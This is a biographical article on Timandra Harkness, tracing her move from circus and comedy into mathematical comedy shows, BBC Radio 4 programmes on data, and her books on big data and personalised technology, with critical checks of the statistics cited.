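# Timandra Harkness: comedian, broadcaster and writer on technology and data

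## From comedy to mathematics, 1997 to 2019

Timandra Harkness is a British writer, broadcaster and comedian who works mostly on statistics, data and technology. Her broadcasting includes the BBC Radio 4 series *FutureProofing*, and she has written two books on how data and technology affect the people who use them. She began on the stage and had been joking about science for well over a decade by the time she took a degree in mathematics.

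### Circus, improvisation and a goat

Her first degree, at Bulmershe College in Reading, was in film and drama with art and art history. In Grimes's 2021 podcast interview, *Welcome To The Clearing*, she gave the course much of the credit for her habit of asking why. The tutors did not let students use the word "realism" until the final year, when they spent a term on what it meant. She intended to direct films, and eventually wrote and directed two shorts that played at festivals, but she first drifted into stage management and lighting. A director who kept talking about the flying trapeze then persuaded her to try it.

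Harkness had no aptitude for it but kept at it for several years. In *On Stage*, a page of her website, she writes, "the more I pointed my toes the harder people laughed". So she became a clown. She toured with a tented circus, did street shows and visual theatre, and joined Instant Wit, a Bristol improvisation company in which Grimes also performed. She remembers getting in with an improvised song in praise of bowling. She took up stand-up after that.

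In 1997 Harkness won a Nescafé-sponsored column-writing competition in the *Independent*. Entrants had to write under titles taken from the company's slogans. She picked one about drinking the milk if you want something mild and mellow, and told a half-remembered childhood story in which her family borrowed a goat, hauled it up a lane on a string, and found the next morning that it had gone home unmilked. She says in *Writing* that the prize was her first laptop. She told Grimes that this was more or less how she got into journalism.

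### Angels, neutrinos and a formula for jokes

Science entered her work almost by accident. Around the time of the 1999 solar eclipse, she and Linda Cotterill were writing a comedy about two angels who lose their jobs in heaven and move to Earth. The angels understand the laws of the cosmos but are baffled by human beings, so the writers gave them an astronomer as a contrasting flatmate. Physics World's *Astronomy meets angels in a divine comedy* describes how John Brown, then Astronomer Royal for Scotland, advised on the science. He suggested that the character could work on the unsolved question of why detectors were catching fewer neutrinos (very light particles that stream out of the Sun) than theory predicted. One explanation was that neutrinos change type on the way, and that the detectors responded poorly to the other types. A laboratory in Sudbury, Canada, was looking for this effect.

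*No Future in Eternity* played at the Edinburgh Fringe in 2000, and Radio 4 broadcast an adaptation on 24 July 2001. Two days after the recording, physicists announced that they had found the oscillations. Harkness called this "the occupational hazard in writing scientific comedy".

Her next collaborator was a scientist. Helen Pilcher had a doctorate in stem-cell biology and a parallel life as a stand-up, and the two women knew each other only from comedy clubs. In Stats + Stories' *Big Data and Big Laughs*, a podcast interview recorded in 2020, Harkness described bumping into Pilcher over coffee at a Royal Society meeting on stem cells, where each was surprised to find the other. Both were tired of what comedians usually talked about, which was sex, drink, drugs and the differences between men and women. (Harkness conceded that she had since done shows on several of these, with data.)

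They called themselves the Comedy Research Project, and their stated aim was to prove the hypothesis that science can be funny. The pair wrote the show in 2002 for the first Cheltenham Science Festival, according to Pilcher's author note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Bring Back the King* (2016), though accounts often date the act to 2004. In June 2004 they performed on three Tuesdays at the Dana Centre, the Science Museum's venue for adult debate in London. The Lecture List's *Five Top Things in Science* (2004) advertised a countdown of great discoveries, a gene-splicing game show called The Splice is Right, a singalong with Elvis about black holes, and a re-enactment of early flight in which volunteers had to catch the scientist. On her website, Harkness calls the act the first comedy science double act in the UK. No independent source confirms that, but she limits the claim to the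 UK, and in the 2020 interview she said she thought a couple of men in Australia were already doing something similar.

To publicise the Dana Centre run the pair released an equation for the perfect joke, which Chortle's *Formulaic comedy* (2004) took apart with some relish:

x = (fl + no) / p

Here x is the comic value of the joke, f the funniness of the punchline, l the length of the build-up, n the number of slapstick incidents, o the pain they cause and p the number of puns. Only the product fl reflects real joke-writing craft. Harkness explained at the time that a long build-up can carry a weaker punchline, while a short one needs a better one. But nobody can measure f or o, and the formula scores one-liners badly and shaggy-dog stories well. A joke with no puns means dividing by zero, which Chortle said would make it infinitely funny. Jimmy Carr and Bernard Manning, comedians of very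 different generations, both called the formula nonsense. It is hard to tell how seriously Harkness and Pilcher meant it, since Pilcher said she thought people could use it when writing gags.

### Your Days Are Numbered

Harkness made her name in mathematical comedy with *Your Days Are Numbered: The Maths of Death*, which she wrote and performed with Matt Parker, a mathematician turned stand-up. It first ran in Edinburgh in August 2010, though some accounts date it to 2012, apparently because of a later tour. In July 2010, *Laugh in the face of death* (2010), a notice in the Cambridge online maths magazine *Plus*, announced previews in London and a month at the Assembly rooms in George Street. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, helped to pay for the show, and the notice included a joke that this meant the performers were not allowed to make things up. According to the *Biography*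 on Harkness's website, the show drew average audiences of 100.3 at the Fringe, then toured the UK and Australia.

In his Chortle review, *Your Days Are Numbered*, Bennett (2010) thought a lecture on statistics and death at 11:30 in the morning was about the hardest show to sell at the Fringe, but he enjoyed it. Parker warmed up the audience by working out cube roots of numbers they called out. The show then covered what kills people, how often, and how they can improve their odds. Bennett found the tone light and unpatronising, and thought the facts were the best part.

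The most useful of those facts was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which lets people compare otherwise unrelated dangers. By the show's figures, a traveller incurs one micromort for every 230 miles by car and one for every 6,000 miles by train. A 460-mile journey therefore carries a risk of 2 micromorts by car and about 0.08 by train. The car is about 26 times as dangerous, though both risks are tiny. These figures are averages, and a sober driver on an empty motorway runs a smaller risk than a teenager on a wet country road.

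The same arithmetic applies to the show's publicity. Plus reported that cows kill 20 Americans a year, which in a population of about 310 million is roughly 0.065 micromorts each, the equivalent of a 15-mile drive. The notice also gave ticket-holders a 0.000043 per cent chance of dying during the performance, or 0.43 micromorts. That is about the ordinary death rate of a middle-aged adult over an hour, the length of the show, so the figure includes no extra risk from being in the theatre.

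Bennett's review puts the risk of a single cigarette at 1.4 micromorts and that of an ecstasy tablet at one, and he asks which of them is illegal. The cigarette figure is almost certainly inverted. The usual figure, which goes back to a list of everyday risks that the physicist Richard Wilson published in 1979, is one micromort for every 1.4 cigarettes. That makes one cigarette about 0.7 micromorts, so on these numbers the tablet is riskier. It is unclear whether the mistake was made on stage or by Bennett. The political point still holds in a weaker form, because people rarely smoke just one cigarette, and a packet of 20 comes to about 14 micromorts. Micromorts also count a death from a car crash and a death from smoking as equal, although the crash kills on the day and cigarettes take decades.

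The show's claims about drink have aged worst. Bennett came away with the message that people can drink much more than they think and benefit from it, and according to the advance notice, eight bottles of wine a week would halve the chance of dying of a heart attack. Observational studies of the period did find fewer heart attacks among drinkers, but a man who halves his risk of a fatal heart attack is no better off if his risks of cancer, liver disease and accidents rise by more than that risk fell. The comparison groups in many of those studies were also poor, since "non-drinkers" included people who had given up because they were already ill. When Jinhui Zhao and colleagues pooled 107 studies in 2023 and corrected for such problems, the benefit of light drinking for overall survival was no longer significant, and mortality was clearly higher in men who drank 45 grams of alcohol a day or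 more and in women from 25 grams. Eight bottles of wine a week is about 80 grams a day, or more than 70 British units a week, five times the 14 that the UK's chief medical officers have advised as a ceiling since 2016.

The show was more accurate about weight. It claimed that being slightly overweight is not a significant issue, and a large review by Katherine Flegal and colleagues in 2013 found slightly lower mortality among overweight people than among people of normal weight. Three years later, the Global BMI Mortality Collaboration looked only at people who had never smoked and had no chronic disease at the start, because smoking and illness can cause both weight loss and death. In that group, mortality was about 7 per cent higher in the lower half of the overweight range and about 20 per cent higher in the upper half. The show's claim was therefore too strong, though it is nearly right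 for someone only a few pounds overweight.

### A closet mathematician

Harkness has said more than once that she came to science through comedy, whereas many scientists take up comedy to explain their subject. In the Stats + Stories interview she said that comedy had "reignited" her curiosity about science and mathematics, and that she had gone on to take a degree. The word suggests an earlier interest, and in the same interview she said she had always liked maths, while knowing it was a minority taste. Her conversation for Plus' *Living Proof*, a 2023 podcast episode about how someone from the arts and humanities came to love mathematics, includes passages on "coming out as a closet mathematician" and on understanding "enough to ask the right questions". The second is close to how she has described her job elsewhere. She considers herself more a writer than a statistician, and is content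 to let other people provide the answers.

She studied mathematics and statistics in her spare time with the Open University, the British distance-learning university, and took the degree in 2017. She did so partly for enjoyment and partly because of a suspicion she set out in "Seduced by stats?", an article published in February 2012 in *Significance*, the Royal Statistical Society's magazine for general readers. She later said the article came out of her confusion that people who hated maths were getting excited about percentages and newspaper infographics. She liked statistics herself, but could not see why they would. Her guess was that people were treating numbers as an oracle that would tell them what to do at a time when nobody seemed to know. In Popular Science Books' *Timandra Harkness Four Way Interview* (2016), she said that statistics had acquired an "almost mystical status" and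 that this made her uneasy.

It is a hunch about culture, and she offers no survey or experiment to support it. Harkness pointed out the irony in 2020 that people turn to numbers for certainty, when much of a statistician's work is saying how uncertain the numbers are. She had herself helped to write a formula for the perfect joke in 2004, and such formulas get into the newspapers because an equation looks like knowledge. Her unease continued through her radio work and first book, and later led her to take a master's degree in philosophy.

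### Gambling with the audience

Harkness's other shows included a second collaboration with Parker, apparently *Humans v Nature: Engineering FTW* at the 2012 Fringe, two shows that she took to the United States with Harry Witchel, and a "disturbing cabaret" called *Science Burlesque*. In 2013 she performed *BrainSex* with only a rat named Socrates, whose job she described as being male and a rat.

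*BrainSex* dealt with the differences that psychologists report between the sexes. The best-known part of the act came from one of these, an average difference in willingness to take risks. A psychologist friend who was moving to Singapore had given Harkness his laboratory electric shock machine and its seven-page risk assessment. Audience members could bet on a coin toss at even odds. If they lost, Harkness gave them a shock; if they won, they got some money and gave her one. By the end of the tour she had lost money and received far more shocks than she had given. The bet was a vivid demonstration, but it could not show whether men and women differ on average, because only a few people took part each night and all of them had volunteered.

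The show toured until 2015, and *The Lancet Neurology* reviewed it in November 2013. Her next show, *Take Risk*, received four stars from both Three Weeks and Broadway Baby, according to the press quotations she chose for the *Reviews* page of its website. Broadway Baby was impressed that a performer would stake money and risk an electric shock to explain risk aversion.

The machine returned in *Take a Risk*, at the Assembly Roxy in August 2019, this time to illustrate the argument that nobody decides about risk by arithmetic alone. A 50 per cent chance of a shock of strength 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a shock of strength 100 both average out at a strength of 1, but most people would prefer one to the other. Harkness explained to Stats + Stories that someone may accept a large risk of a small shock and still refuse even a very small risk of a large one, because there is a maximum amount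 of pain they are prepared to face. Volunteers first had to read and sign a consent form on stage, which warned people with pacemakers, frightened everyone else and gave the reluctant a graceful way out.

The larger claim was that a society preoccupied with reducing risk forgets that chances can also turn out well. Harkness built the show to run on chance. Steve Heald, reviewing it for the website The Plus Ones, describes numbers drawn from a hat to pick participants, dice rolled to decide what happened next, a chant to the goddess Fortuna, and a marshmallow-eating contest in which the audience bet chips on one another's performance. He found it gentle, thought-provoking and rather silly. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Festival Fringe 2019 review Timandra Harkness Take a Risk* (2019) called it an "informed and provocative introduction" to risk and probability and gave it four stars,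 while The List gave it three.

The most probing review was FringeReview's *Timandra Harkness* (2019). The reviewer liked her and the premise and thought the show worth seeing, but felt it fell somewhere between a Fringe show and an interesting lecture, wanted more on how risk bears on everyday behaviour, and came out unsure how risk differs from probability. That last complaint is serious for a show about risk. Probability is how likely something is, while risk also includes how much it would matter, which the shock machine was meant to make people feel. The Take a Risk website quoted the review's compliments and its mention of the fortune cookies but left out the complaint.

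## Radio 4 and the first book, 2014 to 2021

Harkness had contributed to Radio 4, the BBC's national speech station, for more than a decade before she began broadcasting there regularly about data. In *Radio*, an older page of her website, she guesses that her first contribution was a topical pun for a comedy show. Besides the play about the angels, she recorded travel features on bull-riding in Texas, camping with Australians at Gallipoli and crossing the Channel by microlight.

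Harkness found steadier work on *The Human Zoo*, a programme about social psychology that ran from 2013 to 2016. She was resident reporter for all eight series, which Michael Blastland presented with the psychologist Nick Chater. One edition covered hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was easy to predict.

In 2014 she presented two documentaries of her own. *Data, Data Everywhere* was about big data, meaning very large, varied and often automatically collected datasets that computers analyse to find patterns and make predictions. This seems to be the programme for which she asked the American scholar Christine Rosen to define big data. Harkness told Stats + Stories that Rosen called it an oracle, which was much how Harkness already thought people treated statistics.

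*Personality Politics*, broadcast on 20 May 2014, covered brain-scan studies of political attitudes and what they might mean for campaigning. Darren Schreiber of the University of Exeter was a guest, according to the university's *Does brain structure determine your political views?*. In 2013, he and his colleagues had published a study of 82 people who played a gambling game in a brain scanner. Democrats and Republicans took similar risks, but different parts of their brains were active, and the researchers could use activity in two of those regions to identify a person's party about 83 per cent of the time. The result does not settle whether brain structure determines political views, since years of partisanship might also change the brain.

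### FutureProofing

*FutureProofing* began in 2014 and ran to six series. Harkness presented it with Leo Johnson, a former World Bank economist who, according to The Annual Hotel Conference's *Leo Johnson* (2018), headed the "disruption" practice at the accountancy firm PwC. Each episode examined one idea, such as home, fashion or reality. The pair travelled to meet people who were trying to change it, and asked experts in science, politics and philosophy what would follow.

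For the April 2016 edition on ageing, they went to California to meet scientists who hoped to stop age-related decline. The University of Oxford's *Professor Sarah Harper to speak on Radio 4's FutureProofing about Ageing* (2016) says that they also explored which ideas would have to change if people lived to 150 and beyond. That is well past the longest verified life, Jeanne Calment's 122 years, but even much shorter lives raise questions about when to retire or how many careers to have.

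According to the episode guide to BBC Radio 4's *FutureProofing*, "Opportunity" went from a tough council estate in north London to Harvard laboratories where researchers were working on ways to augment the brain. The episode considered whether algorithms might discriminate against whole sections of the population, and whether cheap entry to new markets might let in people whom the old economy had kept out. In "Apocalypse" the presenters visited a NASA laboratory in Los Angeles and the site of the Chernobyl disaster. They heard how artificial intelligence might hasten the end of humanity or help to prevent it, and how titanium wafers could carry a library of human knowledge into deep space. The guide often presents opposing possibilities in this way, without committing either presenter to a forecast.

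Chartable's *The Future of the Future* describes a more reflective edition, about whether the future is dead now that science fiction writers spend so much of their time on the present. Harkness liked this sort of question best. She told Popular Science Books in 2016 that the series kept returning to whether there is anything about human beings that machines cannot model. She thought there was, but had trouble saying what it was.

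### What makes data big

She returned to the subject in *Big Data: Does Size Matter?*, which Bloomsbury Sigma published on 2 June 2016 and reissued as an updated paperback a year later. According to her website, anyone who can read a newspaper can read the book. By then she had spent about five years working on the ideas in radio programmes and at dozens of public events.

The story starts with a wolf bone that somebody cut 57 notches into about 30,000 years ago. It continues through the Domesday Book, which William the Conqueror used to find out what he could tax, to the beginnings of statistics and computing. Harkness likes to explain a statistical idea through the person who first had it. A favourite is John Graunt, a London haberdasher who studied the city's death records in the seventeenth century. She told Stats + Stories that Graunt found about 18,000 deaths from causes other than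 plague in one plague year, compared with 7,000 or 8,000 in the years on either side. He concluded that most of the extra 10,000 had also died of plague, and that somebody had written down the wrong cause. Statisticians now call this excess mortality, and they used it to count the dead in the Covid pandemic.

Size is only part of her definition of big data. For the rest she built what she calls a backronym, choosing the word first and then finding ideas to fit its letters:

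- D is for diverse data, or dimensions. Different kinds of data about the same person or thing add up to a fuller picture.
- A is for automatic, because phones, tills and websites collect data by default.
- T is for time. Data that arrive continuously form a series, which an analyst can project into the future.
- A is for artificial intelligence. Given examples of sick and healthy people, say, a computer works out its own rules for telling them apart.

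The brain scientist Paul Matthews gave her the best illustration of the first letter. He said that a great many brain scans are just large data. They become big data when a researcher links them to patients' records, postcodes and local weather, and then asks a question that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Matthews wanted to know whether patients who got more sunshine declined more slowly. A correlation would not have proved that sunshine helped, since sunnier places can also be richer, but looking for one would have been an easy way to find something worth testing. Such reuse also raises the problem of consent, because a patient who agrees to a scan has not obviously agreed to every later use of the data.

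### Collisions, mosquitoes and barbecues

Much of the middle of the book is cheerful. Mind Tools' *Big Data*, an audio summary for managers, describes her visit to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where 170 data centres in 40 countries share the processing for an experiment. The summary gives 30 million gigabytes as one day's data, but CERN's own figure in those years was roughly 30 million gigabytes a year. Kaul (2019), in *Big Data*, a review for the *Journal of Scientometric Research*, mentions 40 million megabytes a second for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator. At that rate the collider would produce as much data in under 13 minutes as CERN stored in a year, so the computers have to discard almost all of it immediately.

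In *Big Data*, a review for the Popular Science Books site, Clegg (2016) was struck by a plan to monitor mosquitoes from airships and find out which diseases the insects were spreading, and where. The commercial examples are more everyday. Tesco's loyalty card let the supermarket tailor its offers to each customer, and the couple who developed it sold their share for more than $100 million. Black Swan Data, a forecasting firm, worked out when shops should stock up on burgers and charcoal for the first sunny weekend of the year.

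One of the hopeful medical examples, IBM's Watson, which Kaul mentions, has dated badly. The computer system was supposed to help doctors treat cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

### Prediction and the person

Harkness wrote *Guest Post: Big Data* for the book's launch. In it, she says her publisher predicted that she would need 550 cups of tea to finish the manuscript. She thought this laughably low and started a spreadsheet. When she found that she rarely drank more than two cups a day, she bought a tea trolley, partly to avoid falling short of the estimate, but she drank only 254 cups in total.

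Her own forecast had rested on a hunch, and she had counted only the tea she drank at her desk. The prediction had also changed her behaviour, a serious problem when predicting what people do. If a police force sends more officers to a predicted trouble spot, they will probably record more crime there, and the prediction will look right. The post ends by praising Black Swan Data, which published it on its blog and called her a long-time friend, so that part is best read as publicity.

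She made a related point to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site. An online calculator predicted that she would die at 84, then at 89 when she typed in a posher postcode nearby. She called this nonsense. The prediction is reasonable as a statement about averages, because people in richer areas do live longer. But typing in a new postcode doesn't improve anyone's health, and plenty of people die ten years or more either side of the average. Harkness doesn't object to a hospital using averages to decide how many crutches to buy.

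The book's more troubling cases involve profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour by comparing their data with other people's. A bank might refuse someone a loan, or an employer might reject an applicant, because of a pattern in data from social media and elsewhere. In Britain, the Data Protection Act of 1998 already let people ask an organisation to reconsider some fully automated decisions, though few can have known it. Mind Tools therefore overstates the British position when it says that there is no appeal against a machine's decision.

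The Kirkus review of *Big Data* highlights a grimmer practice, using police records of someone's friends and acquaintances to forecast whether that person will be involved in a killing. Chicago police piloted a list based on such forecasts. Jessica Saunders and colleagues evaluated the pilot in 2016 and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

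Harkness responds that "the autonomous self cannot be quantified". Mind Tools calls this something of a statement of faith, and it is hard to disagree. A lender can misjudge many individuals and still make money if it is right often enough, so it has no need to quantify anyone's self.

Her argument was better in 2020, when she had a concrete case. The pandemic had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, and the regulator, Ofqual, awarded grades by algorithm. As Harkness explained to Stats + Stories, the algorithm took each school's results from the previous three years and gave the school a similar spread of grades. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the algorithm assigned the grades in that order. If one pupil in 20 had usually failed, the pupil ranked last out of 20 would probably fail, however hard she had worked. The method made allowances for classes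 whose earlier exam results were much better or worse than usual, and it treated very small classes differently.

Ofqual replied that it had checked the results by sex, ethnic group and poverty, and that no group had lost out. Harkness objected that a method can be fair to every group on average and still be unfair to the people in it. She conceded that exams are unfair too, and that writing an algorithm at least forces its designers to decide what they mean by fairness. She favoured human judgement because a person can notice a prejudice and correct it, whereas an algorithm does what its programmers told it to do. But people do not always notice. When the government replaced the algorithm's results with teachers' grades, the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter the year before to well over a third.

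By this time she was less puzzled by the technology than by the eagerness to hand decisions over to it, which she attributed to a lack of vision and self-confidence in politics. She took up the subject in her second book.

### Did big data win the votes of 2016?

The 2017 paperback has an extra chapter on Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum. Many people blamed or credited micro-targeting for the results. This is the practice of sending different advertising or political messages to small groups chosen by their data profiles. Harkness doubted that it had swung either vote, and thought that fear of big data was turning into a moral panic.

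Later research mostly supports her. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections was about zero. But Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and an effect too small for most experiments to detect could matter in a contest that close. The Brexit vote was less close, with a margin of more than a million votes.

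She concludes that big data has at least as much power to do good as harm and is not inherently evil. She worries that people will end up as datapoints and objects to others using "our most personal information" without consent, but she compares intelligent marketing to a personal butler. The book closes with practical advice on privacy. In 2017 she gave a TEDx talk titled "What is Knowledge in the Age of Big Data?".

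Reviewers disagreed about how even-handed she had been. Publishers Weekly's *Big Data* (2016) found her treatment of surveillance balanced and thoughtful. Clegg, who gave the book five stars, pointed out that her section on misuse quotes only activists and sceptics. He could not see why she disliked a husband and wife tracking each other's phones. He also thought she was too trusting about smart meters, which he believed benefit electricity companies more than customers. These complaints hardly amount to a charge of bias, since he found her too critical of some uses of data and too trusting of others, but his point about whom she quotes is fair because the book asks readers to make up their own minds.

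Chemistry World's *Big data: does size matter?* praised the butler and the insistence on human intuition. Some references date this review to October 2014, which cannot be right because it lists the price of the 2016 hardback. Kaul warned that anyone who wants to work with big data will need another book. Clegg and Mind Tools grew tired of the footnotes about tea.

### Better arguments

Harkness's next series, *How to Disagree: A Beginner's Guide to Having Better Arguments*, went out in August 2018. Moss (2018), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, lists the philosopher Clare Chambers among the guests. According to Penguin's audiobook page, *How to Disagree* (2018), Harkness sorted disagreements into those about interests, morals, facts, strategy and taste. The sorting is useful because each kind needs different handling. Two neighbours who dispute where a boundary runs can check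 the deeds, but if they agree on the boundary and one wants a taller hedge, they will have to bargain. Her advisers included a trade union negotiator and an expert on neighbour disputes.

In *We are forgetting the vital art of constructive disagreement*, a City AM article accompanying a repeat of the series, Harkness argued that people value democracy for itself, as a way to settle political differences without violence, as well as for the chance that their own side will win. In *How to change entrenched positions in a climate of dogma*, Ince, a comedian who also works in science broadcasting, told *Big Issue* readers to stay off social media on Wednesday mornings until they had heard the programme.

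Two documentaries followed in 2019. *Divided Nation*, broadcast on 21 December, nine days after a general election dominated by Brexit, was about whether Britain was really more divided than at any time in fifty years or only felt that way. The other was *What Has Sat-Nav Done to Our Brains?*, a question on which there is some evidence. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that, among 50 regular drivers, those who had relied most on satellite navigation had the worst spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in the heavier users.

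*Steelmanning*, in 2021, was a sequel to *How to Disagree*. To steelman is to state an opponent's argument in its strongest form before answering it, the reverse of attacking a straw man. Its subjects included nuclear power, surveillance technology, what people eat and how they die. An opponent of nuclear power who steelmans would start with the case that reactors provide steady, low-carbon electricity from very little land, and that coal has killed far more people for the same amount of power, rather than with a supporter who shrugs off Chernobyl. The opponent would then have to answer that case when objecting to cost or waste. A weakness of the method is that the strongest argument for a position may not be the one its supporters hold, so it helps to ask them.

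### What is still on the air

Biographies of Harkness are an unreliable guide to her current work. The events company 5x15 still lists her as resident reporter on *The Human Zoo*, although the archive of the Battle of Ideas, an annual debating festival, was using the past tense for that job by 2018. Harkness's current biography says she writes and presents *FutureProofing*, but the newest of the 31 episodes in its BBC Radio 4 podcast feed is "Apocalypse", from 24 April 2019, and her current *Radio* page refers to "all 6 seasons" as finished work.

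The same biography lists a series called *Political School*. It probably dates from between 2021 and May 2024, because it is missing from her 2021 radio page but appears in a version of the biography from before May 2024. That version also listed her as the spare presenter of *Profile*, Radio 4's series of short portraits of people in the news, but she has since removed the line. None of her best-known series appears to be in production. She still goes on other people's programmes to explain technology and statistics, and on *BBC Inside Science* she once tried to sum up, in two minutes, the work of a winner of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

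## Technology Is Not the Problem, 2024

Harkness planned her second book as a sequel to *Big Data*, with more detail on how companies collect data, build profiles and aim advertisements at people. When she was writing the first book, people were surprised and horrified to hear that this went on. Nearly a decade later, most had some idea of it but kept using the services. She told Iona Italia on a 2024 Quillette podcast, *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*, that she had become "more interested in the why than the how".

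People say they hate profiling, but they also dislike it when the profile is wrong. Harkness, for example, did not mind that Twitter took her for a man, but an advertisement for Aston Villa's football kit outraged her because her profile picture showed her in a Liverpool hat.

She found her explanation when a conference organiser invited her to Berlin to tell fashion companies what data was doing to their industry. Harkness, who wears plain black T-shirts, found the invitation hilarious. But while preparing the talk, she realised that fashion companies had always sold people ways to show others who they were, and that people now did much of this online. In *The narcissism of the digital world*, an extract from the book in the online magazine Spiked, Harkness (2024) calls personalising technology "a continuation of fashion by other means". HQ, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the book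 on 23 May 2024.

### From Ford to the feed

The first three of the eleven chapters in *Technology is not the problem* (2024) describe how goods, media and politics moved from a "mass century" to the Personalised Century, Harkness's name for the present era, in which companies and campaigners tailor all three to individuals. She says the mass century began with the Industrial Revolution and the personalised one got going in the 1960s or 1970s. She told Italia that historians would "have a fit" at how sweeping this account was.

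Ford once sold everyone much the same car. A customer now picks the engine, the trim and perhaps a heated steering wheel, and pays a deposit before Ford starts building. The Israeli designer Danit Peleg imagines people buying clothes as digital designs and printing them at home. Harkness saw that this was partly a throwback, since her mother had bought paper patterns and sewed clothes to fit. Plenty of poorer people had bespoke clothes this way if somebody at home could sew, which weakens the claim in the Spiked extract that only the rich used to have bespoke products.

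A viewer used to choose a channel and see what everyone else watching it saw, at the same time. A phone now shows each person a different feed. Maps have also become personalised. Harkness used to carry a London A-Z, an atlas that was the same for every reader, and now follows a blue dot along a route that an app has worked out for her.

Harkness treats the British miners' strike of 1984–85 as a turning point from politics built on class and economics to politics built on identity. She also concedes that "we still live in a mass society". The car with the heated steering wheel still comes off an assembly line, and a handful of companies run the feeds.

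### On average, a man of 30

The fourth chapter deals with profiling, which Harkness tried on herself. She took an online personality test from the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre and then let its software analyse her Twitter account. The software classed her as male and about 30, and she is neither. Her interests on Twitter included maths, motorcycles, science and engineering, and she admitted that she would also have guessed a man from such a list.

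The centre's software compared Harkness's tweets with those of earlier volunteers who had given their age and sex. It labelled her "male, about 30" because that described the volunteers whose tweets most resembled hers. If 80 of every 100 people who tweet as she does were men, "male" would be the best single guess for each person, but it would be wrong for 20 of them. Better data might reduce the 20 errors to ten, but those ten women would still be shown the advertisements for beard care.

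The research behind such tools is real but less impressive than its reputation. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict their traits. Harkness mentions their most quoted finding, that liking curly fries was associated with higher intelligence. The correlation between predicted and measured intelligence was 0.39, so the likes accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Predictions of sex were much more accurate.

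Whether a mistake matters depends on the use. An advertiser only has to be right more often than chance, but Harkness pointed out to Italia that errors are serious in diagnosing illness or identifying dangerous people. False alarms can also be more common than most people expect. In a city of a million with 100 dangerous residents, software that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones.

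Her deeper complaint is that the profile starts to replace the person. In *The Digital Mirror of Narcissus* (Quillette, 2024), she writes that technology steers her life along tracks chosen for her "digital double". Software selects job advertisements and dating suggestions for the double, and she never learns what it left out. A profile can record what somebody is, such as a woman or a motorcyclist, but not who she is or what she might decide to do next. Hannah Arendt drew much the same distinction in *The Human Condition* in 1958.

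### A dollar for a football fan

Profiles make money through real-time bidding, an automatic auction of advertising space that takes place while a web page loads. When a person clicks on a link, the page begins to load with an empty space. The company that fills the space, often Google or Meta even on sites they do not own, invites bids and tells bidders the time, the place and whatever the profile suggests about the person, such as an interest in engineering or a past purchase from some shop. Advertisers' software sends back bids. The company rejects any that break its rules, for instance because the person keeps seeing the same advertisement, and usually gives the space to the highest remaining bidder. Harkness said this takes microseconds, but about a tenth of a second is closer, which is still too quick to notice.

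Harkness took her example of the pricing from guidance on using Google Ads. An advertiser might bid $1 to reach a soccer fan and $1.32 to reach a male soccer fan in Argentina. She did not break down the increase, but Google multiplies such adjustments, so premiums of 20 per cent for the country and 10 per cent for the sex would produce it. The higher bid pays for itself if the narrower audience is at least 32 per cent more likely to buy the product.

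The auction can also cause unintended harm. Italia raised the case of job advertisements that reach fewer and fewer women because men are more likely to click on them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker tested a neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and reported in 2019 that about 20 per cent more men than women had seen it. But the women who saw it were more likely to click than the men. Women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers bid more for their attention.

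The same profiles let political parties micro-target voters. Harkness still doubts that micro-targeting decided the votes of 2016, but her objection in the second book does not depend on whether it works. Parties have always printed one leaflet for Woolwich and another for Kensington, but everybody in Woolwich got the same one and could argue about it. On social media, a party can promise different things to two people in the same street, and neither knows what the other has heard. "We're not part of one big conversation," she told Italia.

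Meta has kept a public archive of political advertisements since 2018, so a determined voter can look up what a party is telling other people on Facebook. Journalists and researchers also use it. Harkness is concerned about losing the conversation between neighbours, which the archive does much less to support.

### The need to be seen

In the middle chapters, Harkness explains why people put up with all this. She traces the modern idea of the self back to Michelangelo, Machiavelli and Luther, then follows the growth of choice. For most of history, people had narrow public roles and little say in them. Now they can choose how to live, so they also have to work out who they are. With no fixed role to confirm that they have got it right, they look to other people. Likes, replies and personalised feeds give them that confirmation instantly, a little at a time.

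She argues that the insecurity led to the technology: "We have personalising technology because of our shrinking sense of who we are." She includes herself among the people who care too much about how strangers respond to them online.

Much of her evidence comes from outside technology. She cites the singer Sam Smith, who announced a change of pronouns in 2019 and hoped fans would "see me like I see myself now". She also cites Kevin Price, a porter at Clare College, Cambridge, and a Labour councillor who had joined his first trade union in 1975. Price resigned from the city council because he could not support a motion stating that trans women are women and trans men are men. He said he supported equal rights and legal protections but thought the council should not take a side on a disputed statement. Students lobbied the college to dismiss him, but he kept his job.

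Harkness disagrees with people who compared the students to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who hunted communists in 1950s America. McCarthy feared what communists might do to the United States, whereas she thinks the students feared that Price would not see them as they saw themselves. A student could also have objected for a more ordinary reason, doubting that Price would treat everyone at the lodge fairly, as a porter has to.

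She used the same reasoning to forecast that identity, rather than AI, will be the idea that most shapes Western societies over the next 30 years or so. She expected AI to be everywhere, but in the background. The forecast is hard to judge because she gave no way of measuring the influence of either, and because the two are not really alternatives. Companies can use AI to sell the kind of recognition she describes, for example through chatbots that remember and flatter their users.

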